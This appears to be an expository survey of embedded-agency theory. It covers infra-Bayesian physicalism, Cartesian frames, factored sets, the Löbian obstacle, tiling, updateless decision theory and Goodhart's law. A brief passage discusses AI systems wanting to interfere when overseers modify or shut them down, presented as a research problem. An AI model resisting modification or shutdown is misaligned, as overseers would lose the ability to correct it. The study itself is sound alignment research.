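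In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* called the lack of a connection to learning theory the framework's "biggest hole". It left bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns to future work. Kosoy has renamed the framework Formal Computational Realism, which fits better with the terms academic philosophers use. She adds that one can even view it as a rejection of physicalism, since in this framework a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about computations.

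Researchers have also applied the theory to quantum mechanics, which Kosoy considers a good test because physicists disagree about what the equations describe. In her proposal, the universe measures every observable quantity at once. Each quantity has its usual quantum probabilities, and there is complete Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the idea with examples and theorems, but calls the underlying framework "still somewhat tentative".

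### What the theory specifies

Of the criteria for a formal problem statement, the theory does best on defining what counts as the agent. Orseau and Ring could identify their agent only at the start, and Meulemans and colleagues kept AIXI's action and observation channels. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent is wherever its program is running. It still has a fixed set of possible actions and observations, but the theory doesn't designate any part of the physical world as its camera or hands. The drawback is that the exact program defines the agent, so a successor with better code isn't the same agent, however similar its goals.

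The class of worlds is wide and almost precisely defined. Kosoy and Appel say that the prior should favour simple hypotheses, but they don't define such a prior, although Kosoy thinks doing so wouldn't be hard. They also assume that the sets of programs and physical states are finite and that the time horizon is fixed.

The score has two levels. The loss function ranks policies, and somebody has to supply it. Kosoy and Appel then score whole programs by how hard it would be to match them by luck. If $\xi$ is a distribution for drawing policies at random and $G^*$ is the policy that the program $G$ actually follows, its physicalist intelligence is

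$$g(G)=-\log\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi)\le L_{\mathrm{pol}}(G^*)\big]$$

With base-2 logarithms, a program scores 10 bits if only one in 1,024 random policies does at least as well. At one level the agent picks a policy, and at the other anyone outside can compare programs. The statement is non-trivial because, whenever policies differ in loss, programs that follow the higher-loss ones score lower.

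Infra-Bayesian physicalism handles resource limits less well. The score sets no limit on the memory or time that $G$ uses to choose its actions, so, like AIXI's score, it rewards results without penalizing computation. The later definition of learning does describe how performance should improve with computing time, but only by ignoring the computation's effects on the world.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that the theory's breadth is evidence that it captures something deep. Kosoy developed it to stop agents from giving their own cameras a special place in physics, and it also turned out to cover decision theory, unobserved goals, reasoning about one's own existence and several other topics. An arbitrary fix for the first problem probably wouldn't have done that. The argument has some force, but these topics aren't independent. The single decision to attach loss to computations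 lets agents care about things they don't observe and also lets us compare two agents' goals directly.

Kosoy's own account is more modest. Filan asked her whether physicalism would help with each of five topics associated with naturalized induction. Kosoy agreed that it would deal with world models that include the agent. She thought infra-Bayesianism would be enough without physicalism for logical uncertainty and for a first study of agents that improve themselves, if the agent also had a computer to experiment with. She had no good solution yet for games between agents that can read each other's code, but these didn't seem to need physicalism unless the players were in different universes. Infra-Bayesianism, in her view, already had a notion of what would follow if a computation had a different result, and physicalism only had to define it more carefully.

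## Cartesian frames

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, like the theories before it, uses one way of separating the agent from everything else. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) instead fixes a set of possible worlds and studies every way of making that separation.

People often divide the same situation into agent and environment in different ways. In a football match, we might treat a team as one agent, with the pitch and the opposing team as its environment. We might instead treat the goalkeeper as the agent, in which case her ten team-mates are also part of the environment.

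Garrabrant's post was the first in a sequence of twelve. A year later, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers.

### A table of possible worlds

Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ is a triple $C=(A,E,\cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of the environment's options, and the function $\cdot:A\times E\to W$ gives the world that results from each pair.

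If both sets are finite, we can write the frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. It looks like the payoff table of a two-player game, but with worlds in the cells instead of payoffs. A row can stand for an entire policy and a cell for an entire history, so one table can cover a year of someone's life. Mathematicians call these frames Chu spaces.

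Garrabrant illustrates the theory with an agent that sees the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The four worlds are $ur$ and $ud$, where the agent has the umbrella in the rain and in the dry, and $nr$ and $nd$, where it goes without.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | $ur$ | $ud$ |
| Do not carry | $nr$ | $nd$ |
| Carry only if it rains | $ur$ | $nd$ |
| Carry only if it is dry | $nr$ | $ud$ |

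The table has no sensors or limbs in it. Garrabrant recovers their roles from the pattern of worlds. He represents a property of the world by the set $S$ of worlds that have it. The agent can ensure $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$, and prevent $S$ if some row lies entirely outside it. It controls $S$ if it can do both:

$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C)=\{S\subseteq W:\exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E,\ a\cdot e\in S\}$$

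$$\mathrm{Prevent}(C)=\{S\subseteq W:\exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E,\ a\cdot e\notin S\}$$

$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C)=\mathrm{Ensure}(C)\cap\mathrm{Prevent}(C)$$

Each row of the umbrella table contains two worlds, so the agent can ensure four two-world sets: $\{ur,ud\}$, $\{nr,nd\}$, $\{ur,nd\}$ and $\{nr,ud\}$. It can also ensure any set that contains one of these, for a total of nine. It can prevent the same four sets and all their subsets, also nine in total. It therefore controls exactly four sets, the ones it can both ensure and prevent. They correspond to whether the agent has the umbrella and whether that suits the weather.

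The agent gets wet only in $nr$, so staying dry is the set $\{ur,ud,nd\}$. The agent can ensure this set by always carrying the umbrella. But it can't prevent the set, because it can't make it rain, so it doesn't control whether it stays dry.

Observation is harder to define without an input channel. Garrabrant's idea is that an agent observes something if its choice can depend on it. For any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent must also have an option that amounts to "do $a_0$ if $S$ holds and $a_1$ if it doesn't". Formally, $S$ is in $\mathrm{Obs}(C)$ if for all $a_0,a_1\in A$ there is an $a\in A$ such that, for every $e\in E$:

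$$a\cdot e\in S\Rightarrow a\cdot e=a_0\cdot e,\qquad a\cdot e\notin S\Rightarrow a\cdot e=a_1\cdot e$$

Let $S=\{ur,nr\}$, the worlds where it rains. If $a_0$ is "carry" and $a_1$ is "do not carry", the option we need is "carry only if it rains". The table has a row for every combination of a rainy world and a dry one, so the required option exists for every other pair too. The agent can therefore observe whether it rains. The only other sets it can observe are the set of dry worlds, the empty set and all of $W$.

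If the agent has to decide without looking, the last two rows disappear, because in this theory seeing the weather is simply having more options. The agent still controls whether it has the umbrella, but it no longer controls whether the umbrella suits the weather and no longer observes the rain.

A third column can represent a meteor that hits the earth before the agent is born, with the same world $m$ in all four rows. The agent then controls nothing, because it can't ensure any set that leaves out $m$ or prevent any set that includes $m$. But it can still ensure that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes, and if we assume there is no meteor by deleting its column, the agent regains its four controllable sets. A frame can include worlds where the agent never exists, whereas AIXI's formula could represent the agent's destruction only as poor or missing percepts.

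### Why an agent can't observe what it controls

Garrabrant's first theorem is that if $E$ is not empty, no set is both controllable and observable. The proof is short:

1. Suppose $S$ is both. Since the agent can prevent $S$, it has an option $a_0$ whose results are all outside $S$. Since it can ensure $S$, it has an option $a_1$ whose results are all inside.
2. Since it can observe $S$, it also has an option $a$ that copies $a_0$ when the result is in $S$ and copies $a_1$ when it isn't.
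3. Pick any $e$ in $E$. If $a\cdot e$ is in $S$, it equals $a_0\cdot e$, which is outside $S$.
4. If $a\cdot e$ is outside $S$, it equals $a_1\cdot e$, which is in $S$. Both cases are contradictions.

The impossible option is "if $S$ holds, make it false, and otherwise make it true". It resembles the program that does the opposite of what a reflective oracle predicts. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, but a frame can't do this because each cell contains one definite world.

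The theorem needs at least one column. Without any, every claim about all the environment's options is trivially true, so an agent with any options would control and observe everything. A set can be both observable and ensurable, but only if it contains every world in the table.

If we treat the umbrella carrier and the weather as a single agent, its frame has four rows and one column. It controls every set except the empty set and $W$, and can observe only those two. A bystander with one row and four columns controls nothing and observes everything, because an agent with one option trivially follows any policy. This is far from the ordinary meaning of "observe", since even a stone, which has only one option, observes the whole world by this definition.

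Frames have no built-in time, but Garrabrant saw a hint of time in the theorem, since what an agent observes seems to come before what it controls. For example, suppose Ann chooses the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Ben sees it and chooses the second, and Ann sees that and chooses the third. Ann's frame has eight rows, because she has two choices for the first digit and four rules for choosing the third based on the second. It has four columns, because Ben can choose 0, choose 1, copy Ann's first digit or reverse it.

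Ann can't observe Ben's digit in this frame, because her first choice can't depend on it. But we can move her first choice into the environment, which gives her point of view after she makes it. The four columns are now the possible pairs of first and second digits, and she has 16 rows, one for each rule that turns a pair into a third digit. In the new frame she can observe Ben's digit but no longer controls her own first one. Repeating this step produces a series of frames in which an agent never gains control of anything or loses the ability to observe anything.

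### Translating between frames

To compare two agents, we need a way to put one in the other's situation. Suppose $C=(A,E,\cdot)$ and $D=(B,F,\star)$ are frames over the same worlds. A morphism from $C$ to $D$ consists of two functions. One, $g$, translates the options of $C$'s agent into options of $D$'s agent, and the other, $h$, translates the options of $D$'s environment into those of $C$'s. For every $a$ in $A$ and $f$ in $F$, they must satisfy:

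$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$$

The equation requires that we get the same world whichever translation we use. In *Cartesian Frames*, a talk with the same title as the later paper, Garrabrant (2020) describes a morphism as an interface through which $C$'s agent can deal with $D$'s environment. If there is a morphism from $C$ to $D$, $D$'s agent is in this sense at least as strong as $C$'s.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway, and who then discovers a third road through the countryside. The "worlds" here are numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

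| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from the original two-row frame to the three-row one that matches each road and each kind of weather with itself. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the country road always gives her 6, which isn't in the smaller table.

Two rows with identical entries are the same option for the agent, and the same goes for columns. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore call two frames biextensionally equivalent if they match, up to relabelling, once we delete the duplicates.

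Duplicates often appear when we describe the world in less detail. In another of their examples, an agent may or may not ask for chocolate, and gets fruit if it doesn't ask or if there is no chocolate. The table has four columns, since the fruit may be apples or oranges and there may or may not be chocolate. If we record only how much the agent enjoys its snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, columns that differ only in the kind of fruit become identical, so two columns are enough.

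A coarser description can also change what an agent observes. If we describe each world only by its weather, the two rows for the umbrella carrier who decides without looking become identical. The agent then counts as observing the rain, but only because we have left out the one thing it can affect.

### Teams, parts and promises

One agent is a subagent of another if, roughly, it plays a game that decides what the other does. To make this exact, let $D=(A,E,\cdot)$ be the larger agent's frame. We need a second frame, $Z=(B,F,\star)$, whose "worlds" are the larger agent's options. The smaller agent picks $b$, everything else that influences the larger agent picks $f$, and $b\star f$ is what the larger agent does. Combining the two frames gives the smaller agent's view of the whole world:

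$$b\diamond(f,e)=(b\star f)\cdot e$$

Its environment consists of pairs $(f,e)$, which cover both its colleagues and the world outside. A frame $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if $C$ is equivalent to a frame built this way.

Suppose a hallway light is on whenever at least one of two people has their switch on. Together they have two options, light on and light off, and nothing outside interferes, so as a team they control the light. For either person alone, the other is part of the environment:

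| | Other switch on | Other switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Own switch on | light on | light on |
| Own switch off | light on | light off |

Each of the two team members can ensure that the light is on, but not that it is off. Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of team member a multiplicative subagent, because the team's choice combines its members' choices.

They also count an agent that has made a promise as a subagent of its earlier self. If the driver commits herself never to take the country road, her table loses that row, and she becomes an additive subagent of the driver with three roads. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a later post in the sequence, describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative ones as having less refined options. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of subagency combines the two, so we can always get from the larger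 agent to the smaller one by first deleting some of the larger agent's options and then giving the smaller agent a share in choosing among the rest.

However, the definition doesn't always distinguish the part from the whole. Suppose two people are jointly choosing between cake and pie, and one of them can order cake, order pie or leave the choice to the other. She is a subagent of the pair. But if she promises not to leave the choice to the other, her two remaining rows form a table equivalent to the pair's, so the pair is also a subagent of her.

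Still, one definition covers both an agent's parts and its later selves, which is some evidence that embedded agency is one problem. Subsystem alignment is concerned with the parts and robust delegation with the later selves, and Garrabrant has said that early drafts of "Embedded Agency" used the word "subagent" in the titles of both sections. But the definition covers only what each agent can do, so a loyal team-mate and a treacherous one with the same options have the same frame. Garrabrant and colleagues say the theory might help people ask whether the members' values match the group's, but they don't answer that question.

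### A language or a problem?

Cartesian frames precisely define what counts as the agent, the item on the yardstick that Orseau and Ring handled worst. We can draw the agent's boundary in several places and prove how the resulting agents are related. The theory contributes much less on the other items. The worlds can be any set, with no weights. There is no score, no task at which an agent could fail, no limit on memory or computing time, and no rule for choosing a row.

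Garrabrant and colleagues would like to add probabilities over the environment's options, so that they could say that an agent maximises expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add. Limits on computation look harder, because the definition of a frame allows a row however much computation it needs. In Soares's Heating Up game, for example, whoever writes the table decides whether to include a row for reversing the hash and taking all ten prizes. Garrabrant also regards connecting frames to logical uncertainty as a major open problem. A frame starts from a given set of possible worlds, but an agent that hasn't worked out all of mathematics may not know which worlds are possible.

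Writing down a frame also requires assuming what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In the five-and-ten problem, a table whose rows lead to 5 and 10 is a valid frame, and so is one whose rows lead to 5 and 0. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the table can have a column for each of the twin's moves, and defecting is then better in both columns. It can also have a single column, in which the twin always makes the same move as the agent, and then cooperating is better. Both tables are Cartesian frames over the same worlds, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. The disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory therefore becomes a disagreement about which table to write.

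The theory also does not identify agents. If we swap the rows and columns of the umbrella table, we get a frame in which the weather is the agent and controls whether it rains. Frames treat both sides alike, and to apply one to a deterministic world, we must already have decided to regard something in it as having options. Demski and Garrabrant had called dividing the universe in this way most of the work, and frames carefully describe a possible result of that work.

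Garrabrant would accept much of this. He introduced frames as "a calculus of what the agent could do", not a theory of what agents do or should do, and suggested that others could add utilities and behaviour later. He wanted frames to replace the usual model, in which an agent exchanges actions and observations with its environment, and that model is not a theory of choice either. The Alignment Newsletter similarly introduced the sequence as a paradigm.

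This is a fair reply to the charge that the theory is incomplete, but it means accepting that Cartesian frames are not yet a formal problem statement. The older picture was worth adopting partly because Hutter used it to state a definite problem, and neither the sequence nor the paper uses frames to state one.

A few people have built on the theory. Ramana Kumar formalised Cartesian frames in HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs, as he mentions in the discussion of Garrabrant's later talk *Finite Factored Sets*. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to any number of agents and adds a weaker form of control, in which an agent can bring something about with a given degree of certainty if the other agents behave in particular ways.

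### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant soon turned to a related theory centred on time. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), he explains why he thinks agents make time confusing. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave another one behind. The agent's decision physically comes after the predictor fills the box, but it is easy to think of the decision as coming first.

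Garrabrant hopes to remove such loops by separating levels of description. A rough model of the decision comes before the box is filled, and the detailed physical decision comes after. The standard mathematics of cause and effect, which Judea Pearl developed, uses diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It has trouble when one variable is just a coarser version of another, as the rough model is of the detailed decision.

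His alternative is the finite factored set. To factor a set, we choose several questions about its elements so that each combination of answers fits exactly one element. "Is it raining?" and "is there an umbrella?" factor the four umbrella worlds. So do "is it raining?" and "does the umbrella suit the weather?"

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, uses factorizations to infer which of two things came first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains on 30% of days, and that someone carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Rain and umbrellas are then correlated, but the correlation alone doesn't show which came first. The person's choice suits the weather 90% of the time whether or not it rains, so whether it suits the weather is independent of whether it rains. If that isn't a coincidence, we can treat these two variables as the factors.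 The rain factor alone determines whether it rains, while we need both factors to determine whether the person carries an umbrella. In Garrabrant's theory, this puts the rain earlier.

Factored sets keep the idea of deriving time from how possible worlds combine, but drop the division into agent and environment. A frame always combines two sets of options, and several cells can contain the same world, as in the umbrella table, where eight cells contain four worlds. A factored set can have any finite number of factors, and each combination gives a different element. Garrabrant also connects factored sets to probability by proving that conditional orthogonality, a structural relation between questions, holds exactly when the questions are conditionally independent under every probability distribution that fits the factorization.

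AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) presents finite factored sets as a way to model dependencies, such as those between chess players who anticipate each other's moves, without taking belief or agency as basic. The theory contains no agent, so it is even less of a problem statement about agents than Cartesian frames were. The introduction to the *Finite Factored Sets* sequence leaves embedded agency to future writing.

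### Is being an agent relative too?

Cartesian frames let us choose which agent to talk about. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a reference frame. They adapt a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009, which gives an agent four properties, and they argue that each one depends on a prior choice:

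- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may or may not count as part of the person. In a learning program with a neural network, we can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and what counts as the best policy can change as a result.
- It is the source of its own actions. One method finds agents by analysing causes and effects, but its answer depends on which variables we include.
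- It has a goal. We could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C as wanting exactly that. We could also describe any behaviour at all as optimal for an agent that gets a reward of zero whatever happens. So we need some further principle to separate real goals from trivial ones.
- It adapts. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

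A reference frame in this sense is a choice on all four points, so it is much broader than a Cartesian frame. Garrabrant's theory makes the boundary precise, and its definition of observation gives one way to specify what an agent responds to, but it leaves out goals. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They give no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no proof, though they suspect the field already has the building blocks for both. They don't cite Cartesian frames.

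Abel and colleagues' examples show that these choices exist, but don't quite establish their stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary, because one possible boundary may be better than another. They themselves mention Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat something as an agent when that is the most useful way to understand it, and suggest turning this into a rule for selecting frames.

The comparison with physics also sets a high standard. Speed depends on a reference frame, but physicists have exact rules for translating between frames, and some quantities are the same in all of them. Morphisms are a modest start on such rules for agents, while Abel and colleagues have no equivalent yet. Garrabrant hoped his theory would help separate the features of agency that stay the same when the description changes from those that don't.

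If they are right, specifying the agent in a formal problem statement takes a reference frame as well as a description of the world, however complete. Somebody has to supply that frame, much as somebody has to choose AIXI's universal machine.

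## Trusting successors and one's own parts

A Cartesian frame can represent an agent's later self or a member of its team, but only by what each can do. Robust delegation and subsystem alignment, the other two of Demski and Garrabrant's four subproblems, concern whether the later self or team member will pursue the agent's goals.

In robust delegation, an agent decides exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor will be much more intelligent than the agent. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, one of the original posts on embedded agency, compares this to planning a royal succession or setting up an organisation that will keep to its purpose. The successor's task is also hard, because it must respect the goals of an agent it can see is confused.

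### Is a successor just a later self?

Demski and Garrabrant include this problem, though it may look more practical and less basic than how to choose an action or model the world. They include it because an embedded agent's future self is just another part of the environment that the agent's present actions affect. A program that edits its own file overnight has done much the same thing as a program that writes a new file, starts it and shuts down. On this view, keeping one's goals and building a successor that shares them are the same task. AIXI never faces this task because nothing can change its policy, and Meulemans and colleagues' problem statement also leaves it out.

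Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI system that can improve itself, and can see the danger of a misaligned successor, has reason to hold back until it knows how to align the improved version. Salib argues that whether a system seeks to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognize this danger, and align the improved version. If an improved version automatically kept the old one's goals, the system would have no such reason to wait.

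But the tasks differ in at least one way. A program can copy its utility function into a successor without understanding it, whereas a person who builds a machine has no such file to copy and must first work out what to write. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) accordingly treats building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given and formally specifying good goals as separate challenges. *Robust Delegation* also concedes that an agent faces the problem of specifying goals "more directly" when it builds another agent than when it relies on its future self.

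Copying a goal into a successor doesn't always work, though, because the successor may discover a physics in which the goal no longer refers to anything, as with Soares's diamonds. An agent that keeps learning may make the same kind of discovery, so it may have to specify its own goals again even if it never builds a successor.

Some designers never have to specify goals. AIXI could program a robot by considering every sequence of keystrokes and typing whichever one led to the most reward. It wouldn't need a definition of what it means for a robot to share its goals. But a designer that can't predict what its robot will do needs a more general reason to trust it.

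The premise therefore seems right about trust, since an agent needs to trust its later self as much as it needs to trust a new machine. It is less convincing about the content of goals, since even a perfectly trustworthy successor would still need a source for its goals.

### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 draft about agents that act only on proofs, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the best-known difficulty with trust. Suppose a program controls a boiler and takes an action only after proving in a formal system $T$ that the action is safe. It could hand control to a faster copy of itself that also uses $T$. It can't predict the copy's actions, but it can establish that the copy will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves $b$ safe.

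Write $S(b)$ for "$b$ is safe". To approve the copy, the program has to get from "the copy will have a proof of $S(b)$" to $S(b)$ itself. So $T$ must prove, for every action $b$ the copy might consider,

$$\Box S(b)\to S(b)$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe. If it proved the principle for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including shutting all the valves with the burner on. A reliable system doesn't prove that. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents the program from approving the copy, even though the copy is exactly as careful as the program.

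The program could get around the obstacle by checking each of the copy's actions in advance, but then it would have to do all of the copy's thinking. It could also adopt a new rule that whatever $T$ proves is true. With this stronger system, $T'$, it can approve a copy that uses $T$, but not one that uses $T'$, as the program itself now does.

Repeating this step gives a series of systems $T_0, T_1, T_2,\dots$, where each $T_{n+1}$ adds to $T_n$ the principle that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. A program that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$, but that last program can't approve a successor this way. Each successor also accepts fewer proofs than its predecessor, which is odd for a program designed to improve itself.

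Starting at a higher level delays the end of the line of successors but doesn't prevent it. A program that combines all the $T_n$ can approve a successor at any level, but it must pick one. If it picks the millionth, the line can continue for at most a million more steps.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the obstacle also appears in Orseau and Ring's setting. In the paper's logical model, an agent using one naive approach can't justify even obviously safe rewrites.

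Proofs are still useful to an outsider. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs attach a proof to every modification, so that we can prove properties of the whole system. In the boiler example, an engineer who accepts that $T$ is reliable can conclude that every approved action is safe, but the program can't draw the same conclusion about its own system. As with Orseau and Ring's definition, the problem is much easier for someone outside the agent.

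### Putting it off forever

An agent can also trust its successors too easily. In one thought experiment, there is an endless line of agents, one for each time step, and at least one of them has to press a button. Each agent is satisfied if it or any later agent presses the button, and each presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will.

The procrastination paradox arises if the agents trust one another's proofs. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have proved that a later agent will. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that someone will press the button later and does nothing. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

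Each agent's belief depends on the next agent's, and no belief in the chain depends on anybody pressing the button. Yudkowsky (2013) describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes the flaw precise. If every theory in an infinite series includes ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. These models contain extra "numbers" that come after all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). The theories can be consistent, but none of them is true of the ordinary numbers. They can prove that an agent presses the button at some step $n$ even though no agent with an ordinary number ever does.

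Reflective oracles don't help. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives each agent an oracle and makes the agent press the button for certain if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. Let $B_i$ be the event that agent $i$ or a later one presses the button. If $B_i$ had a probability below 1, so would $B_{i+1}$, since $B_{i+1}$ implies $B_i$. Agent $i$ would then press the button, which would make $B_i$ certain. So the oracle has to give every $B_i$ a probability of 1. But then no agent has to press the button, and the oracle's answers remain consistent if none of them do.

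A commenter on that post pointed out that the paradox needs an endless chain of agents. If there are only 50, the last one knows that nobody comes after it and presses the button. Another way out is to make pressing the button worth less at each step. If pressing it at step $t$ is worth $0.9^t$, an agent that leaves it to the next one loses a tenth of the value. According to the discussion, we could probably prove good behaviour if events in the far future had little effect on utility. But not everyone wants such a utility function. A commenter asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely.

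Another participant found the paradox hard to take seriously, because so many ways of reasoning fail in infinite situations. This is a fair reason not to expect the paradox to make a real machine put off a task forever, but it is better understood as a test of rules for trusting successors. A person sees at once that someone has to press the button, so a rule that lets every agent wait leaves out something about how trust should work.

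### Trust without prediction

According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest remedies for this difficulty lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. An acceptable rule has to avoid both. We want an agent to trust that its future self will use its intelligence to pursue their shared goals, without predicting exactly what it will do. This is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. For example, someone driving to an unfamiliar city may plan the route but not each turn of the steering wheel, because she trusts herself to handle those as she drives.

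In a 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares argue that a theory of self-improvement shouldn't assume an agent can predict its smarter successor's actions in detail, because an agent that could do so would already be as smart as the successor. They say that standard expected utility theory fails here because it assumes an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent can't know that its future self will act rationally without also knowing what that self will do. Fallenstein and Soares don't expect real agents to rely entirely on proofs, but they considered proofs the best formal model then available of trusting an agent in the abstract.

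The early positive results covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that stop searching once they find an outcome above some threshold. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents would trust themselves.

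Demski and colleagues define trust so that one agent trusts another if, given some set of available modifications, it wouldn't prefer to interfere by modifying the other. The two can be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles on a floor. The definition also applies to people in charge of an AI system. If the system trusts them in this sense, it won't want to interfere when they try to modify it or shut it down.

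Many ordinary agents don't tile, meaning that they wouldn't choose successors that make decisions the way they do. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, an agent that updates its beliefs in the usual way has nothing to gain from paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of $0.5\times100-0.5\times10=45$ dollars, so the agent will rewrite itself into one that pays if it gets the chance.

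Demski and colleagues study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10. In a later version of the theory, the agent chooses its entire policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\mid \text{my policy is }\pi\big]$$

This agent tiles almost automatically, provided a policy's value depends only on how the agent outwardly behaves. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally valuable counterpart that behaves the same way without it. But this result has little to do with trust, since the agent makes every decision in one calculation at the start, when it knows least. The calculation would also be enormous. With 20 possible observations and 10 actions for each, the agent would have to compare $10^{20}$ policies.

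Dai's original version chooses one action at a time:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\mid \text{I respond to }o\text{ with }a\big]$$

An agent that chooses each action separately can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability $q$ to pressing red on the other occasion, it expects $5q$ dollars from red and $10(1-q)$ dollars from green. It therefore presses red if $q$ is above two-thirds, and would do better if it rewrote itself to choose whole policies.

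The main theorem is that, without such coordination problems, the agent that chooses one action at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose a robot could solder its circuits today so that it turns left at a junction tomorrow. Under the theorem's assumptions, this is worth as much as pretending to solder and then turning left. If it doesn't solder, the robot knows it will use the same decision rule tomorrow, and it expects that rule's choice to be at least as good as turning left, so soldering gains it nothing. The robot can conclude this without knowing which way it will turn, as Vingean reflection requires.

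Demski and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the theorem. Each modification can change only one response and can't force further modifications. The agent must also rate "whatever my rule picks" at least as highly as the best option it could identify now. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

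The theorem also assumes that how an agent thinks affects outcomes only through its actions. Soares's Heating Up game breaks this assumption, because an agent that rewrote itself to take the same actions with less computation would stay cooler. Leaving out such effects is an important gap in a theory of embedded agents.

Demski and colleagues would like to use something like logical induction to remove the unrealistic self-knowledge. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and an agent that acts on what it would have committed to at the start would be relying on them. They want the agent to use what it has learned since then, unless it has a good reason not to.

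They illustrate this with the same predictor and a coin of unknown bias, which the agent first sees tossed a few times for practice. Suppose the agent estimates from these tosses that heads comes up 95% of the time. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, paying is worth $0.05\times100-0.95\times10=-4.50$ dollars, and the agent should refuse. If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay as if the coin were fair. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on a logical inductor would produce similar behaviour for mathematical uncertainty.

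Tiling has a formal criterion, which is that the agent never strictly prefers any of the permitted modifications. The criterion is too easy to meet on its own, because even an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies it. A useful problem statement would need to combine tiling with a score for how well the agent does.

### Giving a successor its goals

Value loading is the problem of giving a successor the right goals. It is separate from tiling, because an agent that tiles keeps its goals whether or not they are right.

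Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is one attempt to define what it means for a robot to help a person, in which the robot looks for helpful actions while working out what the person wants. Demski and Garrabrant ask us to imagine trying to help a toddler this way. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing any goal, or may have a goal that makes sense only in terms of things that don't exist. By choosing how we ask questions, we could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. A much smarter successor might see its designers the same way.

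Whatever the designers do write down will probably be a proxy for what they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises it. MIRI lists four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** the highest score is partly luck, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** strong optimisation reaches unusual cases where the proxy and the goal no longer go together.
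- **Causal:** raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- **Adversarial:** other agents deliberately manipulate the proxy.

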